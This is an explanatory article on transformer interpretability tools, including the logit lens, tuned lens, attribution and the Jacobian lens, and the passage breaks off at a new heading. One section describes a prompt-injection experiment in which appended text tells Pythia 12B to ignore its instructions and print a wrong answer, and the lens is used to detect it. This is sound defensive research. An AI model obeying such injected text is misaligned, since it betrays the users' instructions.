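# Logit lens, tuned lens, activation patching, path patching, sparse autoencoders and tensor decompositions: how tools for inspecting transformers differ and combine

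## How a transformer computes, and three ways to look inside it

A transformer is a type of neural network. In a language model, it predicts the next piece of a text from the pieces before it. Nearly all current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers or close variants. Engineers design the architecture and the training process, but training sets the weights, the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the model computes. Nobody knows in advance what procedure the trained model will follow. Mechanistic interpretability is the attempt to work out that procedure from the model's internal states and weights. Its tools include the logit lens, the tuned lens, activation patching, path patching, sparse autoencoders and tensor decompositions. Researchers use them to answer different questions about the same computation, which this section describes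 first.

### One sentence through GPT-2 small

Much of the evidence about these tools comes from one small model, GPT-2 small, and one kind of sentence. OpenAI released the model in 2019. It has 12 layers with 12 attention heads each. In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied how it continues sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store ...", where the right continuation is "Mary". This task is called indirect object identification, and researchers still use it as a test bed.

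The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or word fragments from a fixed vocabulary of about 50,000. In this prompt every word is one token. An embedding table supplies a vector of 768 numbers for each token, and the model adds a second vector that encodes the token's position. The sum is the starting value of the residual stream, the vector that the model carries at each token position and that every layer reads from and adds to. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the residual stream as a communication channel, because it does no processing itself and the layers exchange information only through it.

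Each layer then does two things. Its attention heads go first, and they are the only components that move information between positions. Take a single head at the last token, "to". It computes a query vector from the residual stream there, and a key vector from the stream at every position up to and including that one (never a later one). The dot product of the query with a key, divided by a constant, gives a score for that position, and a function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to one. The head's output at position i is

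output(i) = Σ over j ≤ i of a(i, j) · O V x(j)

where x(j) is the (normalised) residual stream at position j, a(i, j) is the weight, and V and O are two fixed matrices belonging to the head. The weights settle where information comes from, and the product OV settles what the head copies and in which direction it writes it. A head that puts most of its weight on "Mary" can thus carry the identity of that name to the position where the model has to predict the next word.

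The MLP (multilayer perceptron) layer comes after the heads and works on each position separately. One matrix expands the 768 numbers to 3,072, a nonlinear function transforms each one separately, and a second matrix reduces the result to 768 numbers, which the layer adds to the stream. A neuron is one of the 3,072 intermediate values. Roughly, heads route information, and MLP layers transform it or retrieve facts.

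The model normalises the vector in the stream before each head or MLP layer reads it, and once more at the end. It subtracts the mean, divides by the standard deviation and applies a learned scale and shift. Newer models such as Llama 2 use RMSNorm, a variant that does not subtract the mean.

Finally the unembedding, a fixed matrix, turns the last residual stream into one score, called a logit, for each vocabulary token. Softmax converts the logits to probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the sum of the exponentials. TransformerLens is a software library that exposes a model's internal states. Its tutorial *Exploratory Analysis Demo* runs GPT-2 small on a near-copy of the prompt, with a bottle of milk instead of the drink and the names in the other order. "Mary" gets a logit of 18.09 and a probability of 70.07%. "John" gets 15.35 and 4.54%, just behind "the" at 15.38.

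### The logit difference

A single logit means little, because adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged. The constant cancels in the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a chosen wrong one. Here the difference is 18.09 − 15.35 = 2.74, so the model gives "Mary" about e^2.74 ≈ 15.5 times the probability of "John". The logit difference also isolates the choice between the two names from other parts of the prediction, such as whether the next word is a name at all or a word like "the" or "them".

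Over 100,000 sentences of this type, Wang and colleagues found a mean logit difference of 3.56, with the right name ahead of the wrong one 99.3% of the time. But the right name's average probability was only 49%. *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) reports a lower accuracy of 79.7% for the same model on this task, presumably because it uses a stricter test in which the right name has to beat every other token, not just the wrong name. So a model can have a good logit difference and still often write something else.

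When the whole output matters, researchers compare two output distributions using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For each token, they divide its probability under the first distribution by its probability under the second and take the logarithm. They then average these logarithms, weighting each by the token's probability under the first distribution. The result is zero when the distributions are identical, and it grows as the second gives less probability to tokens that are likely under the first.

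### Why the logits split into contributions

No component overwrites the residual stream. Each one adds a vector to it, even when the effect is to cancel something already there. At the last position of the prompt, then, the final vector is the embedding plus 144 head outputs plus 12 MLP outputs. Multiplying a sum by a matrix gives the same result as multiplying each term and adding up afterwards, so the logits are a sum too, as Ferrando, Sarti and colleagues (2024), in *A Primer on the Inner Workings of Transformer-based Language Models*, write out in full. For the two names:

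logit(Mary) − logit(John) = Σ over components c of (u(Mary) − u(John)) · c / s + constant

Here u(Mary) and u(John) are the two names' vectors in the unembedding, c is the vector a component added, and s is the scale by which the last normalisation divides. The normalisation's learned parameters fold into the unembedding and the constant. The constant raises the logit for "John" by about one relative to "Mary" regardless of the sentence, which is one reason the TransformerLens tutorial pairs each prompt with another in which the other name is correct.

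The logits are not strictly a linear function of the parts, because s depends on the whole vector. The usual remedy is to compute s once, from the actual run, and hold it fixed, which makes the split exact for that run. Over eight prompts, TransformerLens recovers a mean logit difference of 3.552 from the final residual stream, the same as in the model's output. Most of this difference comes from a few heads. Two in layer 9 (counting from zero) push the logits strongly towards the right name, while one in layer 10 makes the wrong name about seven times likelier than it would otherwise be.

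This accounting leaves out indirect influence. If a head in layer 9 depends on something that a head in layer 3 supplies, the credit goes to the layer 9 head.

### Features, superposition and the trouble with neurons

The sum shows which component added a vector, but not what the vector means. The usual working assumption is that models represent concepts as directions in activation space (the space of possible values of an internal state). A feature is a direction that stands for one concept or property, such as "this name has occurred before", and the length of the state along that direction gives the feature's strength. When several features are active, the state is their weighted sum. In their survey *Understanding AI from the Inside*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) judge this assumption a useful approximation that holds in some settings, and they list known exceptions.

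The 768 coordinates of the residual stream are no more special than any other directions in it. If we rotate every vector in the stream, and rotate the matrices that read and write it to match, the output stays the same (provided we first merge the normalisation's learned parameters into those matrices). Neurons are different, because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, which gives training some reason to line features up with them. But features often don't line up with single neurons. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic.

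The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving them overlapping directions. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) demonstrated this in *Toy Models of Superposition* by training a tiny network to compress five features of unequal importance into two dimensions and then recover them. When all the features were always active, the network stored only the two most important, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90%, it stored all five, with their directions pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

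In the pentagon, neighbouring unit-length arrows are 72 degrees apart, so if one feature is active at strength 1, a readout along its neighbour gives cos 72° ≈ 0.31 when it should give zero. Readouts along the two arrows further away give −0.81. A nonlinear function that sets negative values to zero removes the −0.81, and a small threshold can remove the 0.31 as well. This works as long as features are rarely active together, because otherwise the errors add up. The number of directions that are almost at right angles to each other grows exponentially with the dimension, so high-dimensional spaces have far more room for features.

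If a layer holds more features than it has neurons, the features cannot each have their own neuron, and some neurons must respond to several. This is a good argument against using single neurons as the unit of explanation, but it is not conclusive. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated the effect in toy networks, and they say it is very unclear what carries over to real ones. Barez and colleagues still class superposition in large language models as a hypothesis, and they point to work by Lecomte and others in which polysemantic neurons appear even though there are enough neurons for each feature to have its own. *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, a 2026 paper, is motivated by Cammarata's proposal that much apparent polysemanticity comes from a neuron generalising across patterns that are in fact related.

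There is also direct evidence that neurons can be a workable unit of analysis, at least for a narrow piece of grammar. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) looked for the neurons that make Llama 3.1 8B match a verb to its subject ("the parents are", "the parent is"). They ranked neurons by estimated effect on the logit difference between the two verb forms, kept the top ones and set the rest to their average values. About 200 neurons were enough to reproduce the model's behaviour almost perfectly. Earlier comparisons had used the MLP layer's output, after the second matrix, where the coordinates are again arbitrary. Measured there, the necessary set was about a hundred times larger. These results don't show that each of the 200 neurons has a single meaning.

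Attention heads and whole layers are also imperfect units of analysis. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) cites evidence that heads are polysemantic too, that layers are too coarse, and that some representations may spread over several layers.

### Three questions and five resolutions

A researcher therefore has to choose both a question and the size of the unit to study. The researcher chooses the unit before collecting any data, as *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks* (2026) points out, and a wrong assumption about the units undermines the analysis that follows. *The Grammar of Transformers* (2026), a review of research on syntax in language models, sorts 140 mechanistic papers in a similar way, by whether their methods observe or intervene and by scale, from the residual stream down to single neurons.

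Observational methods translate an internal state into a form people can read, without changing the run. For the store prompt, one might apply the unembedding to the residual stream halfway up the model and see whether "Mary" already outranks "John". Splitting the logits by component is also observational.

In causal methods, the researcher changes a state, runs the rest of the model, and measures the effect on the output. One such method is ablation, which removes a part of the model by setting its value to zero, to an average, or to its value on another input. *PatchLens* (Lincroft, Chan and colleagues, 2026) describes observation as showing what a model represents and causal methods as showing what it uses.

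The two answers can differ widely, as they do for GPT-2 small's MLP layers. In the TransformerLens tutorial's split by layer, only the attention layers matter to the logit difference, yet the model needs its MLP layers to do the task. Wang and colleagues, who explain the behaviour with a circuit (a subset of components with their connections) of 26 heads, tried removing the MLP layers. The model still did well when they removed any single MLP layer other than the first, but it could not do the task at all when they removed all the MLP layers after the first.

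Structural methods split an activation or a weight matrix into simpler pieces, in the hope that these fit the model's computation better than neurons or heads do. Sharkey and colleagues treat this as the first step of reverse engineering, followed by describing what the parts do and testing the description. A sparse autoencoder splits activations into features. Tensor decompositions split the weights. A tensor is an array of numbers with any number of indices, and the smallest piece in these decompositions is a rank-one matrix, the outer product of two vectors, which reads from one input direction and writes to one output direction.

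A tool's resolution is the size of the unit it describes, which can be a layer, a component (a head, an MLP layer or a neuron), a connection between components, a feature, or a piece of a weight matrix.

| Tool | Kind | Resolution | What it works on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Observational | Layer | The residual stream at one layer and position |
| Tuned lens | Observational | Layer | The same, with a learned correction for each layer |
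| Activation patching | Causal | Layer or component | A state, which the researcher swaps for its value on another prompt |
| Path patching | Causal | Connection | The route from one component to another |
| Sparse autoencoder | Structural | Feature | Activations |
| Tensor decomposition | Structural | Piece of a weight matrix | Weights |

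## Reading a prediction at every layer: the logit lens and the tuned lens

The residual stream has the same number of coordinates at every layer. The unembedding normally turns the last state into logits, but it accepts any earlier state just as well. A pseudonymous blogger, nostalgebraist (2020), in *interpreting GPT*, tried this on GPT-2 and called the method the logit lens. For the state h(ℓ) after layer ℓ, it is

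logit lens(h(ℓ)) = U · norm(h(ℓ))

where norm is the model's final normalisation and U is the unembedding. Softmax then gives a probability for every token in the vocabulary. The method needs no training and costs one extra matrix multiplication per layer. Since every layer only adds to the stream, the final state is h(ℓ) plus whatever the later layers add, and the lens gives the prediction that would result if all those additions were zero. Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023), in *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, call the resulting sequence of distributions, from the first layer to the last, the prediction trajectory.

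### What the logit lens showed on GPT-2

The 2020 post applied the lens to the largest GPT-2 (48 layers, with 1,600 coordinates in its stream) as it processed the abstract of the GPT-3 paper. The top tokens at the earliest layers were sometimes nonsense. Later layers gave guesses with the right part of speech or register, and then better ones. After "an aut", for example, the lens gave "oreceptor" before the correct "oregressive". After "model with 175", it gave "million" and then, at later layers, a comma (the text has "billion"). In most cases the model's final choice already ranked high by the middle layers, as if each layer were refining a guess.

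The input tokens seemed to vanish from the readings after a single layer. By KL divergence, the distribution was already closer to the final output than to the input token, where nostalgebraist had expected a gradual change from one to the other. Readers then pointed out that KL divergence is not symmetric, so it does not measure distance along a path. The input token's rank at each layer suggested a less abrupt change, often staying in the hundreds or thousands out of 50,257.

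One test sentence used the phrase "when people say plasma" twice. The second time, the model predicted "plasma" correctly, but the lens showed the word only in the last few layers. The model must have kept enough information about "plasma" to copy it, in a form the lens did not show. So when a token is missing from a layer's readings, the information may still be there. The post describes the method as showing part of what is going on.

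Much later work counts the layers a prediction takes to form. In *An Attempt to Unraveling Token Prediction Refinement and Identifying Essential Layers*, Kongmanee (2025) gave GPT-2 questions along with several documents, one of which contained the answer. The right token usually reached the top in the middle or later layers. It then took more layers to settle there when the relevant document was in the middle of the prompt than when it was at the beginning or end.

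### Direct logit attribution, and the problem of erasure

Applying the same operation to the vector that a single head or MLP layer adds to the residual stream is called direct logit attribution. Researchers used it to split GPT-2 small's preference for "Mary" over "John" into contributions from single heads. If the normalisation scale is held fixed, the logit lens output at layer ℓ is the sum of the attributions of everything added to the residual stream up to that layer.

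Attribution reflects a component's influence only if the component's vector is still in the stream at the end. In *An Adversarial Example for Direct Logit Attribution*, Janiak, Rager and colleagues (2023) found a case in the four-layer model GELU-4L where it isn't. They measured how much of each component's output b remained in the stream a using the projection ratio, (a · b) / (b · b), which is 1 when all of b remains and 0 when none does.

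For one head in the first layer, the ratio rose to about 1 and stayed there through the second layer. The attention heads of the third layer brought it down to 0.12. Six of those eight heads wrote in the direction opposite to the early head's output, and together they removed a median of 90.7% of it. To check that the six heads were responding to that output, Janiak and colleagues subtracted it from what they copy. The ratio then stayed at 0.91, showing that the later heads had been reading the early head's output and cancelling it.

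Direct logit attribution still credits the early head and assigns the later heads the opposite amount. On random training text, the two sets of contributions had a correlation of −0.702. Janiak and colleagues also wrote four prompts to exploit the flaw. One was "It's in the cupboard, either on the top or on the", which the model continues with "bottom". Attribution gave the early head a clear share of the credit for choosing "bottom" over "top". But when they replaced that head's input with unrelated text 300 times, its share stayed the same. The head favours "bottom" whatever the text, and the later heads remove its output. The same replacement severely changed the result for the heads with the largest attributions on each prompt.

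Janiak and colleagues note that this is one head in one small model. They recommend averaging over prompts with different correct answers, so that a constant preference cancels out. They also recommend adding activation patching, which measures indirect effects as well.

Large contributions that cancel are also common in bigger models, though they may not all be erasure. In *Through the Looking Glass*, Oskin (2026) split logits among single neurons and single channels of attention heads in eighteen models. The contributions against the predicted token added up to a median of seven times the net contribution in its favour. The number of "important" parts therefore depends strongly on which total we use. If we rank parts by absolute contribution, we need between three thousand and two hundred thousand to make up most of the absolute total, but only a few dozen to make up the same share of the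 net. On a model with GPT-2 small's architecture, Oskin could keep just eight parts at the predicting position, set the rest there to zero, and still get the same token.

### When layers use different coordinates

The logit lens also assumes that a middle layer stores content along the same directions as the last layer. A toy example without normalisation shows what happens when this assumption fails. The stream has two coordinates, and the vocabulary has three tokens with unembedding rows Mary (0, 2), John (1, 0) and store (1, 0.5). A token's logit is the dot product of its row with the state.

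| State | Mary | John | store |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final layer: (1, 2) | 4 | 1 | 2 |
| Middle layer, coordinates swapped: (2, 1) | 2 | 2 | 2.5 |
| Middle layer after a map that swaps them back: (1, 2) | 4 | 1 | 2 |

The middle layer holds the same content as the final one, and a later layer can undo the swap, but the lens still ranks "store" first. We can correct the reading by multiplying the state by the matrix with rows (0, 1) and (1, 0) before applying the unembedding.

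The original post already noted that a model could perform the same computation as GPT-2 but rotate its vectors at every layer, which would make the lens useless. It gave two reasons why GPT-2 might not do this. First, each layer adds to its input, so keeping the same coordinates is the easiest thing to learn. Second, weight decay, a penalty on large weights, favours many small changes over one large one.

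These tendencies don't hold equally well for every model. The logit lens extracted little useful information from the GPT-Neo family. A modified version that keeps the model's last layer helped only partly, and on GPT-Neo-2.7B it still gave no interpretable predictions before layer 21. Belrose and colleagues found similar trouble with BLOOM and the smallest OPT model. In more than half the layers of those two models, the top token was often the input token itself, which is rarely a plausible next word.

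They also measured how biased the readings are. They averaged the lens's probability for each token over a large body of text and did the same for the model's final output. For an unbiased lens, the two averages would agree. On GPT-Neo-2.7B, the KL divergence between them was around 4 to 5 bits at most layers, so the lens typically gives a token 16 to 32 times less probability than the final layer does (weighting tokens by how often the model predicts them). By the same measure, the final outputs of Pythia 160M and the much larger Pythia 12B, two models from another family, differ by 0.0068 bits. A bias this large also undermines interpreting a trajectory as a belief that responds to evidence, because one can predict which tokens will gain probability in later layers.

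Part of the cause is that coordinates drift between layers. Belrose and colleagues computed the covariance matrix of the states at each layer of Pythia 12B, which records how much each coordinate varies and which coordinates vary together. The matrices were less similar the further apart the layers were, and they often changed sharply just before the output. A few coordinates also have very large variance at some layers but not at others.

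Oskin found that drift can completely hide a connection between two components. He used the unembedding to describe what one mid-model component writes, and a later component's own layer to describe what that later component reads. The two descriptions had a correlation of −0.02, which rose to 0.28 when he used the later component's layer for both.

### The tuned lens

The tuned lens of Belrose and colleagues puts a learned correction in front of the logit lens:

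tuned lens(h(ℓ)) = logit lens(A(ℓ) h(ℓ) + b(ℓ))

Each layer has its own affine map, which multiplies by a matrix A and then adds a constant vector b. The constant stands in for what the remaining layers add on average, which the logit lens treats as zero. The matrix changes the coordinates, and in the toy example it would be the swap.

To train the maps, Belrose and colleagues froze the model, ran it on text and adjusted A and b to minimise the KL divergence between the model's final distribution and the lens's. They started each A as the identity, so an untrained tuned lens is the logit lens. Training took 250 steps of about 262,000 tokens each, and they could fit a full set of maps in under an hour on eight GPUs. Keeping the unembedding fixed leaves far fewer parameters to train. For GPT-2 small, each A has 768 × 768 ≈ 590,000 entries, while a new unembedding would have nearly 39 million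 per layer.

Perplexity measures how well a distribution predicts the actual next token. A perplexity of 20 is as good as choosing evenly among 20 tokens. The tuned lens had lower perplexity than the logit lens across the Pythia models and on GPT-NeoX-20B, and its perplexity varied less between independently trained models. It also had much lower perplexity on BLOOM and far smaller bias on GPT-Neo-2.7B.

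The maps also seem to capture something fairly stable about the model. A map trained for one layer usually performs only modestly worse on neighbouring layers, and the gap grows as the layers' covariance matrices become less alike (a rank correlation of −0.78). On Vicuna 13B, a chat model fine-tuned from LLaMA 13B, maps trained on LLaMA worked nearly as well as maps trained on Vicuna itself.

### Detecting unusual inputs

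Some applications can use a prediction trajectory as a signal without explaining how the model produced it. Belrose and colleagues tested one such use, detecting prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in the text that a model processes. They gave Pythia 12B nine multiple-choice tasks. In half of the runs, they appended a message telling it to ignore its instructions and print a particular wrong answer. For each prompt, they recorded the log probability of every answer option at every layer, and they fitted standard outlier detectors to the data from normal prompts only.

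The scores below are AUROCs. An AUROC is the chance that an attacked prompt looks more anomalous than a normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The two lens columns use the same detector, local outlier factor. The baseline uses no lens and measures how far a prompt's middle-layer state is from the states of normal prompts.

| Task | Tuned lens | Logit lens | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
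| BoolQ | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| SST-2 | 1.00 | 0.61 | 1.00 |
| ARC-Challenge | 0.81 | 0.80 | 0.57 |
| SciQ | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.75 |
| MC TACO | 0.68 | 0.55 | 1.00 |

Detection with the tuned lens was perfect or nearly perfect on five of the nine tasks, mostly those where the attack ruined the model's accuracy. The gap between the two lenses depends on the detector; with a different one, the logit lens scored 0.89 on BoolQ. The baseline beat the tuned lens on two tasks, lost to it on one and was about level on the rest. So the trajectories carry a warning signal, but one can get much the same signal without translating states into words.

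Trajectories also give a measure of how hard an example is. Belrose and colleagues defined prediction depth as the number of layers after which the top answer stops changing, and compared it with how late in training the model settled on its answer to that example. With the tuned lens, the two were positively correlated on all eleven reported tasks, and the correlation was stronger than with the logit lens on eight. On one of those eight, a task about duplicate questions, the correlation was 0.585 with the tuned lens and −0.340 with the logit lens.

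A third use of the tuned lens is to study prompts whose worked examples contain wrong answers. In BLOOM and GPT-Neo models, the accuracy of the tuned lens's predictions peaked at an early layer and fell to chance by the final layer. Halawi, Denain and Steinhardt had earlier found this pattern with the logit lens, but the logit lens could not show it in BLOOM and GPT-Neo.

*Good Arguments Against the People Pleasers* (2026) used tuned lenses trained by the same procedure to study sycophancy, the tendency of chatbots to agree with their users.

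### Does the learned map do work that the model has not done yet?

The tuned lens can mislead us about when a model works something out. Suppose the state at layer 10 contains "France" and "capital of", but the model looks up the capital only at layer 15. A map trained on many texts to match the final output could learn to turn the France direction into the Paris direction. The tuned lens would then show "Paris" at layer 10, before the model had looked it up.

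Belrose and colleagues have several answers to worries of this kind. First, they train their map to match the model's own final output, so training doesn't reward it for learning facts that the model lacks, as training on the true next words could. The final output includes the work of all the later layers, though, so this doesn't rule out the Paris case.

They also ran two causal tests. In the first, they searched for the directions at a given layer whose removal most changed the tuned lens's output. To remove a direction, they set the state's value along it to its average. They then removed the same directions inside the model and ran the remaining layers. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, a direction's influence on the lens and its influence on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and every direction important to the lens was also important to the model.

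The second test measured whether the lens's output and the model's output change in the same way. The researchers replaced the state's values along the ten most influential directions at a layer of Pythia 160M with values from another text. The resulting changes in the two outputs were better aligned at later layers, and at every layer they were somewhat better aligned for the tuned lens than for the logit lens.

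These are good tests of whether the lens relies on information that the model also uses, and they count against the idea that it picks up accidental correlations. But they don't settle the Paris case. If we erase "France" at layer 10, both the lens and the model stop predicting "Paris", and if we replace it with "Italy", both switch to "Rome". The lens would pass both tests even though it predicts "Paris" five layers before the model does.

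The predictions read from a layer can depend heavily on the map used to decode it. In *How Do LLMs Use Their Depth?*, Gupta, Yeung and colleagues (2025) applied tuned lenses to four models with up to eight billion parameters. At the first layer of Pythia-6.9B, the language's ten most frequent tokens made up over 75% of the top predictions, compared with about a third at the output, and roughly 80% of those early predictions changed later. They concluded that models start from statistical guesses and refine them. The logit lens gives nearly the opposite result for the same early layers, ranking rare tokens highest.

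The tuned lens could show words like "the" in early layers even if the model was not yet predicting anything. If an early state held no information about the next word, the best map would ignore the state and use the constant b to reproduce the overall frequencies of tokens. Gupta and colleagues made two checks. They first showed that the lens's average probability for each token matches that of the final layer, but the training objective pushes towards that anyway. In a stronger check, they retrained the lens with the contribution of "the" to the loss cut by a factor of 1,000, and "the" was still the second most common top prediction in the early layers. This result is hard to explain by the training objective alone, although it concerns a single token.

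They also compared the tuned lens with an independent experiment. They copied the state from a question about sentiment into a run on a multiple-choice question, at the same layer. When they copied it at an early layer, the model answered with one of the letters A to D. From some later layer on, it answered "positive" or "negative". In three of the four models, the tuned lens predicted the layer of this switch, which was the first layer where the valid options filled its top ranks. The prediction failed on Llama3-8B, where other tokens, such as "neutral", stayed in the top ranks around the switch.

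Steering experiments, which add a direction to the stream at one layer to change the output, are less favourable to the tuned lens. Billa (2026), in *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, searched all 26 layers of Gemma-2-2B for the one where steering worked best on each of five kinds of prompt, and checked whether the layer where a lens is most accurate would have been a good choice. The logit lens's most accurate layer was the best one for steering, or practically as good, for four of the five. The tuned lens's most accurate layer was the best one only for geography. For analogies it was layer 21, where steering had 8% of the effect it had at layer 24. In Billa's comparisons, tuned lenses showed concepts two to five layers earlier than the logit lens did.

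We would expect this result if the tuned lens reached answers before the model did, but it isn't proof. Billa's explanation is that steering acts through the model's own unembedding, which the logit lens uses without any correction. The steering directions were also crude, each being the difference between two averages. The result does show that the lens that better predicts the final output can be the worse guide to where one can intervene. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) cites more direct evidence, from Gurnee and others, that the tuned lens tends to skip intermediate steps and jump to the final answer.

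### What a readout in words can miss

Correcting the coordinates does not help when a state contains something other than a prediction. In *Steerable but Not Decodable*, Nadaf (2026) studied function vectors, which are directions that make a model perform a task such as giving a word's plural. Each vector is the average state on prompts with examples minus the average state on prompts without them. In 10 of the 72 combinations of 12 tasks and 6 models, adding the vector worked but the logit lens did not recover the right answer at any layer.

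That isn't so surprising by itself, because Nadaf took these readings from runs without the added vector, in which the model may not have been doing the task. But even after steering, the readings at the intermediate layers barely changed on such tasks in Llama and Gemma models, although the final answers did. The vectors themselves decoded into incoherent lists of tokens. This suggests that the vectors act more like instructions to later layers than like answers.

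Nadaf also tried a simplified tuned lens, which closed only 1 of 14 such gaps. But that version can only rescale and shift each coordinate separately, not move content between coordinates, so it could not undo even the swap in the toy example for states in general. A full tuned lens might have done better. A small nonlinear network trained to find the answers succeeded in 5 of the 10 original cases, though the Paris objection also applies to a trained network of this kind.

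Attribution has a similar limitation. *Logit-Contribution Scoring Identifies Non-Literal Retrieval Heads* (2026) multiplies each head's output by the tuned lens's matrix before scoring it, which corrects for the drift of coordinates between layers. But a head still gets a low score if its output points towards the answer only after a later MLP layer has transformed it. A single affine map per layer, fitted to average behaviour, cannot reproduce a nonlinear step that depends on the rest of the residual stream.

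## The Jacobian lens: a readout built from average causal effects

The tuned lens learns its maps by matching the model's final output, so it can show an answer before the model has computed it. In July 2026, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues at Anthropic introduced the Jacobian lens, which needs no such training, in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They measured how small changes to a middle layer's state affect the model's later output, averaged these effects over many texts, and used the average as the map.

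### From small changes to a readout

A Jacobian is a table of rates of change for a function that takes several numbers and returns several numbers. The entry in row i and column j is the change in output i per unit of change in input j, for very small changes. For example, the function that turns (x, y) into (xy, x + y) has a Jacobian with rows (3, 2) and (1, 1) at the point (2, 3), so raising x by 0.01 there raises the first output by 0.03 and the second by 0.01. The first row is different at other points because the effect of x on the product depends on y, and the effect of y depends on x.

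For the lens, the input is the residual stream h(ℓ, t) after layer ℓ at position t. The output is the final state h(final, t′) at the same position or a later one, and the function is everything the model does in between. Gurnee and colleagues computed these Jacobians on 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each and averaged them into one matrix per layer:

J(ℓ) = average over prompts, t and t′ ≥ t of ∂h(final, t′) / ∂h(ℓ, t)

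To read a state, they multiply it by this matrix and then apply the model's own final normalisation and unembedding:

Jacobian lens(h(ℓ)) = U · norm(J(ℓ) h(ℓ))

If J(ℓ) is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, the Jacobian lens is the same as the logit lens. Gurnee and colleagues usually stopped at the second-to-last layer because including the last layer sometimes made the readings noisier.

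Fitting the lens takes one backward pass (the calculation that yields derivatives) per coordinate of the residual stream for each prompt, but a few prompts are enough. On Claude Sonnet 4.5, the Anthropic model used in most of the experiments, a lens fitted on only ten prompts was better than the logit lens and the tuned lens at finding hidden intermediate steps.

### Why averaging matters

A Jacobian computed for a single input can reproduce the model's output on that input almost exactly. *Large Language Models are Locally Linear Mappings* (Golden, 2025) shows this for models as large as Llama 3.3 70B, using a modified gradient calculation to obtain a separate Jacobian for each input.

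Such a table doesn't separate what a state tends to make the model output from how the model uses that state on that prompt. The invented numbers below show how much a small push along a "spider" direction might raise three logits.

| Prompt | spider | eight | web |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asks how many legs the animal has | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0 |
| Asks what the animal builds | 0.1 | 0 | 0.8 |
| A story about to name the animal | 0.9 | 0 | 0 |
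| A list of small animals | 0.7 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | 0.45 | 0.2 | 0.2 |

From the first prompt alone, we would label the direction "eight". When we average across the prompts, the effect on "spider" is the largest, because the other effects depend on the question. Those effects would shrink further if we averaged across a thousand ordinary texts, since few would contain a question about legs. But an association that recurs in many texts would remain after averaging, so the method reduces this kind of confusion without ruling it out.

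The average also includes later positions. In *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of responses that Anthropic invited, Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why this helps. Right after "Michael Jordan", the next word is unlikely to be "basketball", but it may well come up later, so it is useful for a model that has just looked up facts about Jordan to keep the word available. According to Nanda, versions of the lens restricted to the current position scored only slightly better than the logit lens. If so, most of the measured gain comes from including later positions rather than from correcting the drift of coordinates between layers. He adds that the restricted versions may still be more useful in earlier layers, which the scores don't measure well.

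### Finding steps that the model does not write down

The lens is most useful on prompts where the model has to work out something that appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. On one such prompt, Sonnet 4.5 had to identify Mars before giving its colour. The Jacobian lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red" at successive layers. The logit lens also found "Mars" and "red", but at earlier layers it gave fragments such as "vah". The tuned lens showed "red" from 38% of the way through the model onwards, which is the same problem as reading "Paris" from a layer that holds only "France" and "capital of".

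Gurnee and colleagues chose that example to illustrate the difference, so their tests on six sets of prompts are better evidence. In each set, they knew the intermediate concept in advance and checked how high each lens ranked it. The Jacobian lens did best on all six. Its lead over the logit lens was small on two-step facts and word associations and larger on the other four sets. The tuned lens did worse than both, and it recovered almost nothing on two of the sets, where the next token was a full stop or a line break.

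According to Nanda, a trained map learns what the final layer usually contains when a middle layer contains a certain concept, including anything that later layers typically derive from it. A Jacobian measures what changes if the concept becomes very slightly stronger, which is too small a change to set off much new processing. This explanation seems right but incomplete. A small change can still raise the score for "Paris" on a prompt whose answer is a capital, so the method also needs the averaging.

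The tuned lens had a further problem in the first third of Sonnet 4.5's layers. Its matrix there was practically the identity, and it predicted the output better than the logit lens only because of the constant b, which is the same for every input. The improvement at those layers therefore doesn't reflect what the model has computed so far.

The order is reversed for next-token prediction. The tuned lens was the best of the three at every layer, and the Jacobian lens was the worst through most of the model. Billa's steering experiments on Gemma also suggested that a lens can predict the output well and still be a poor guide to the computation behind it.

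### The J-space

The lens gives one direction per vocabulary token, the corresponding row of U J(ℓ). Gurnee and colleagues call these directions lens vectors. There are more lens vectors than coordinates in the residual stream, so combining enough of them could probably produce any state. To get a meaningful set, the researchers limited the number. The J-space is the set of all weighted sums of a few lens vectors, usually at most 25, with no negative weights. Each choice of vectors gives a different small region, and the J-space is the union of these regions.

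A search algorithm finds the combination that comes closest to a given state. That combination is the state's J-space part, and the rest of the state lies outside the J-space. The limit is 25 because, in the middle layers, adding another vector beyond about 25 typically improved the fit no more than adding a random direction.

The J-space part accounts for only a small share of how much states vary, at most about 10% at any layer after subtracting what random directions would explain. *J-Space* (2026), an explanatory article on Hugging Face, warns that this does not mean 10% of the dimensions or 10% of the information. Variance doesn't measure influence on the output either, and for that Gurnee and colleagues had to change the states. (The "workspace" in their title refers to a theory of conscious access in humans, and the neuroscientists and AI-consciousness researchers among the invited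 commentators see a real functional parallel but differ over how close it is and what, if anything, it implies about consciousness.)

### Swapping one concept for another

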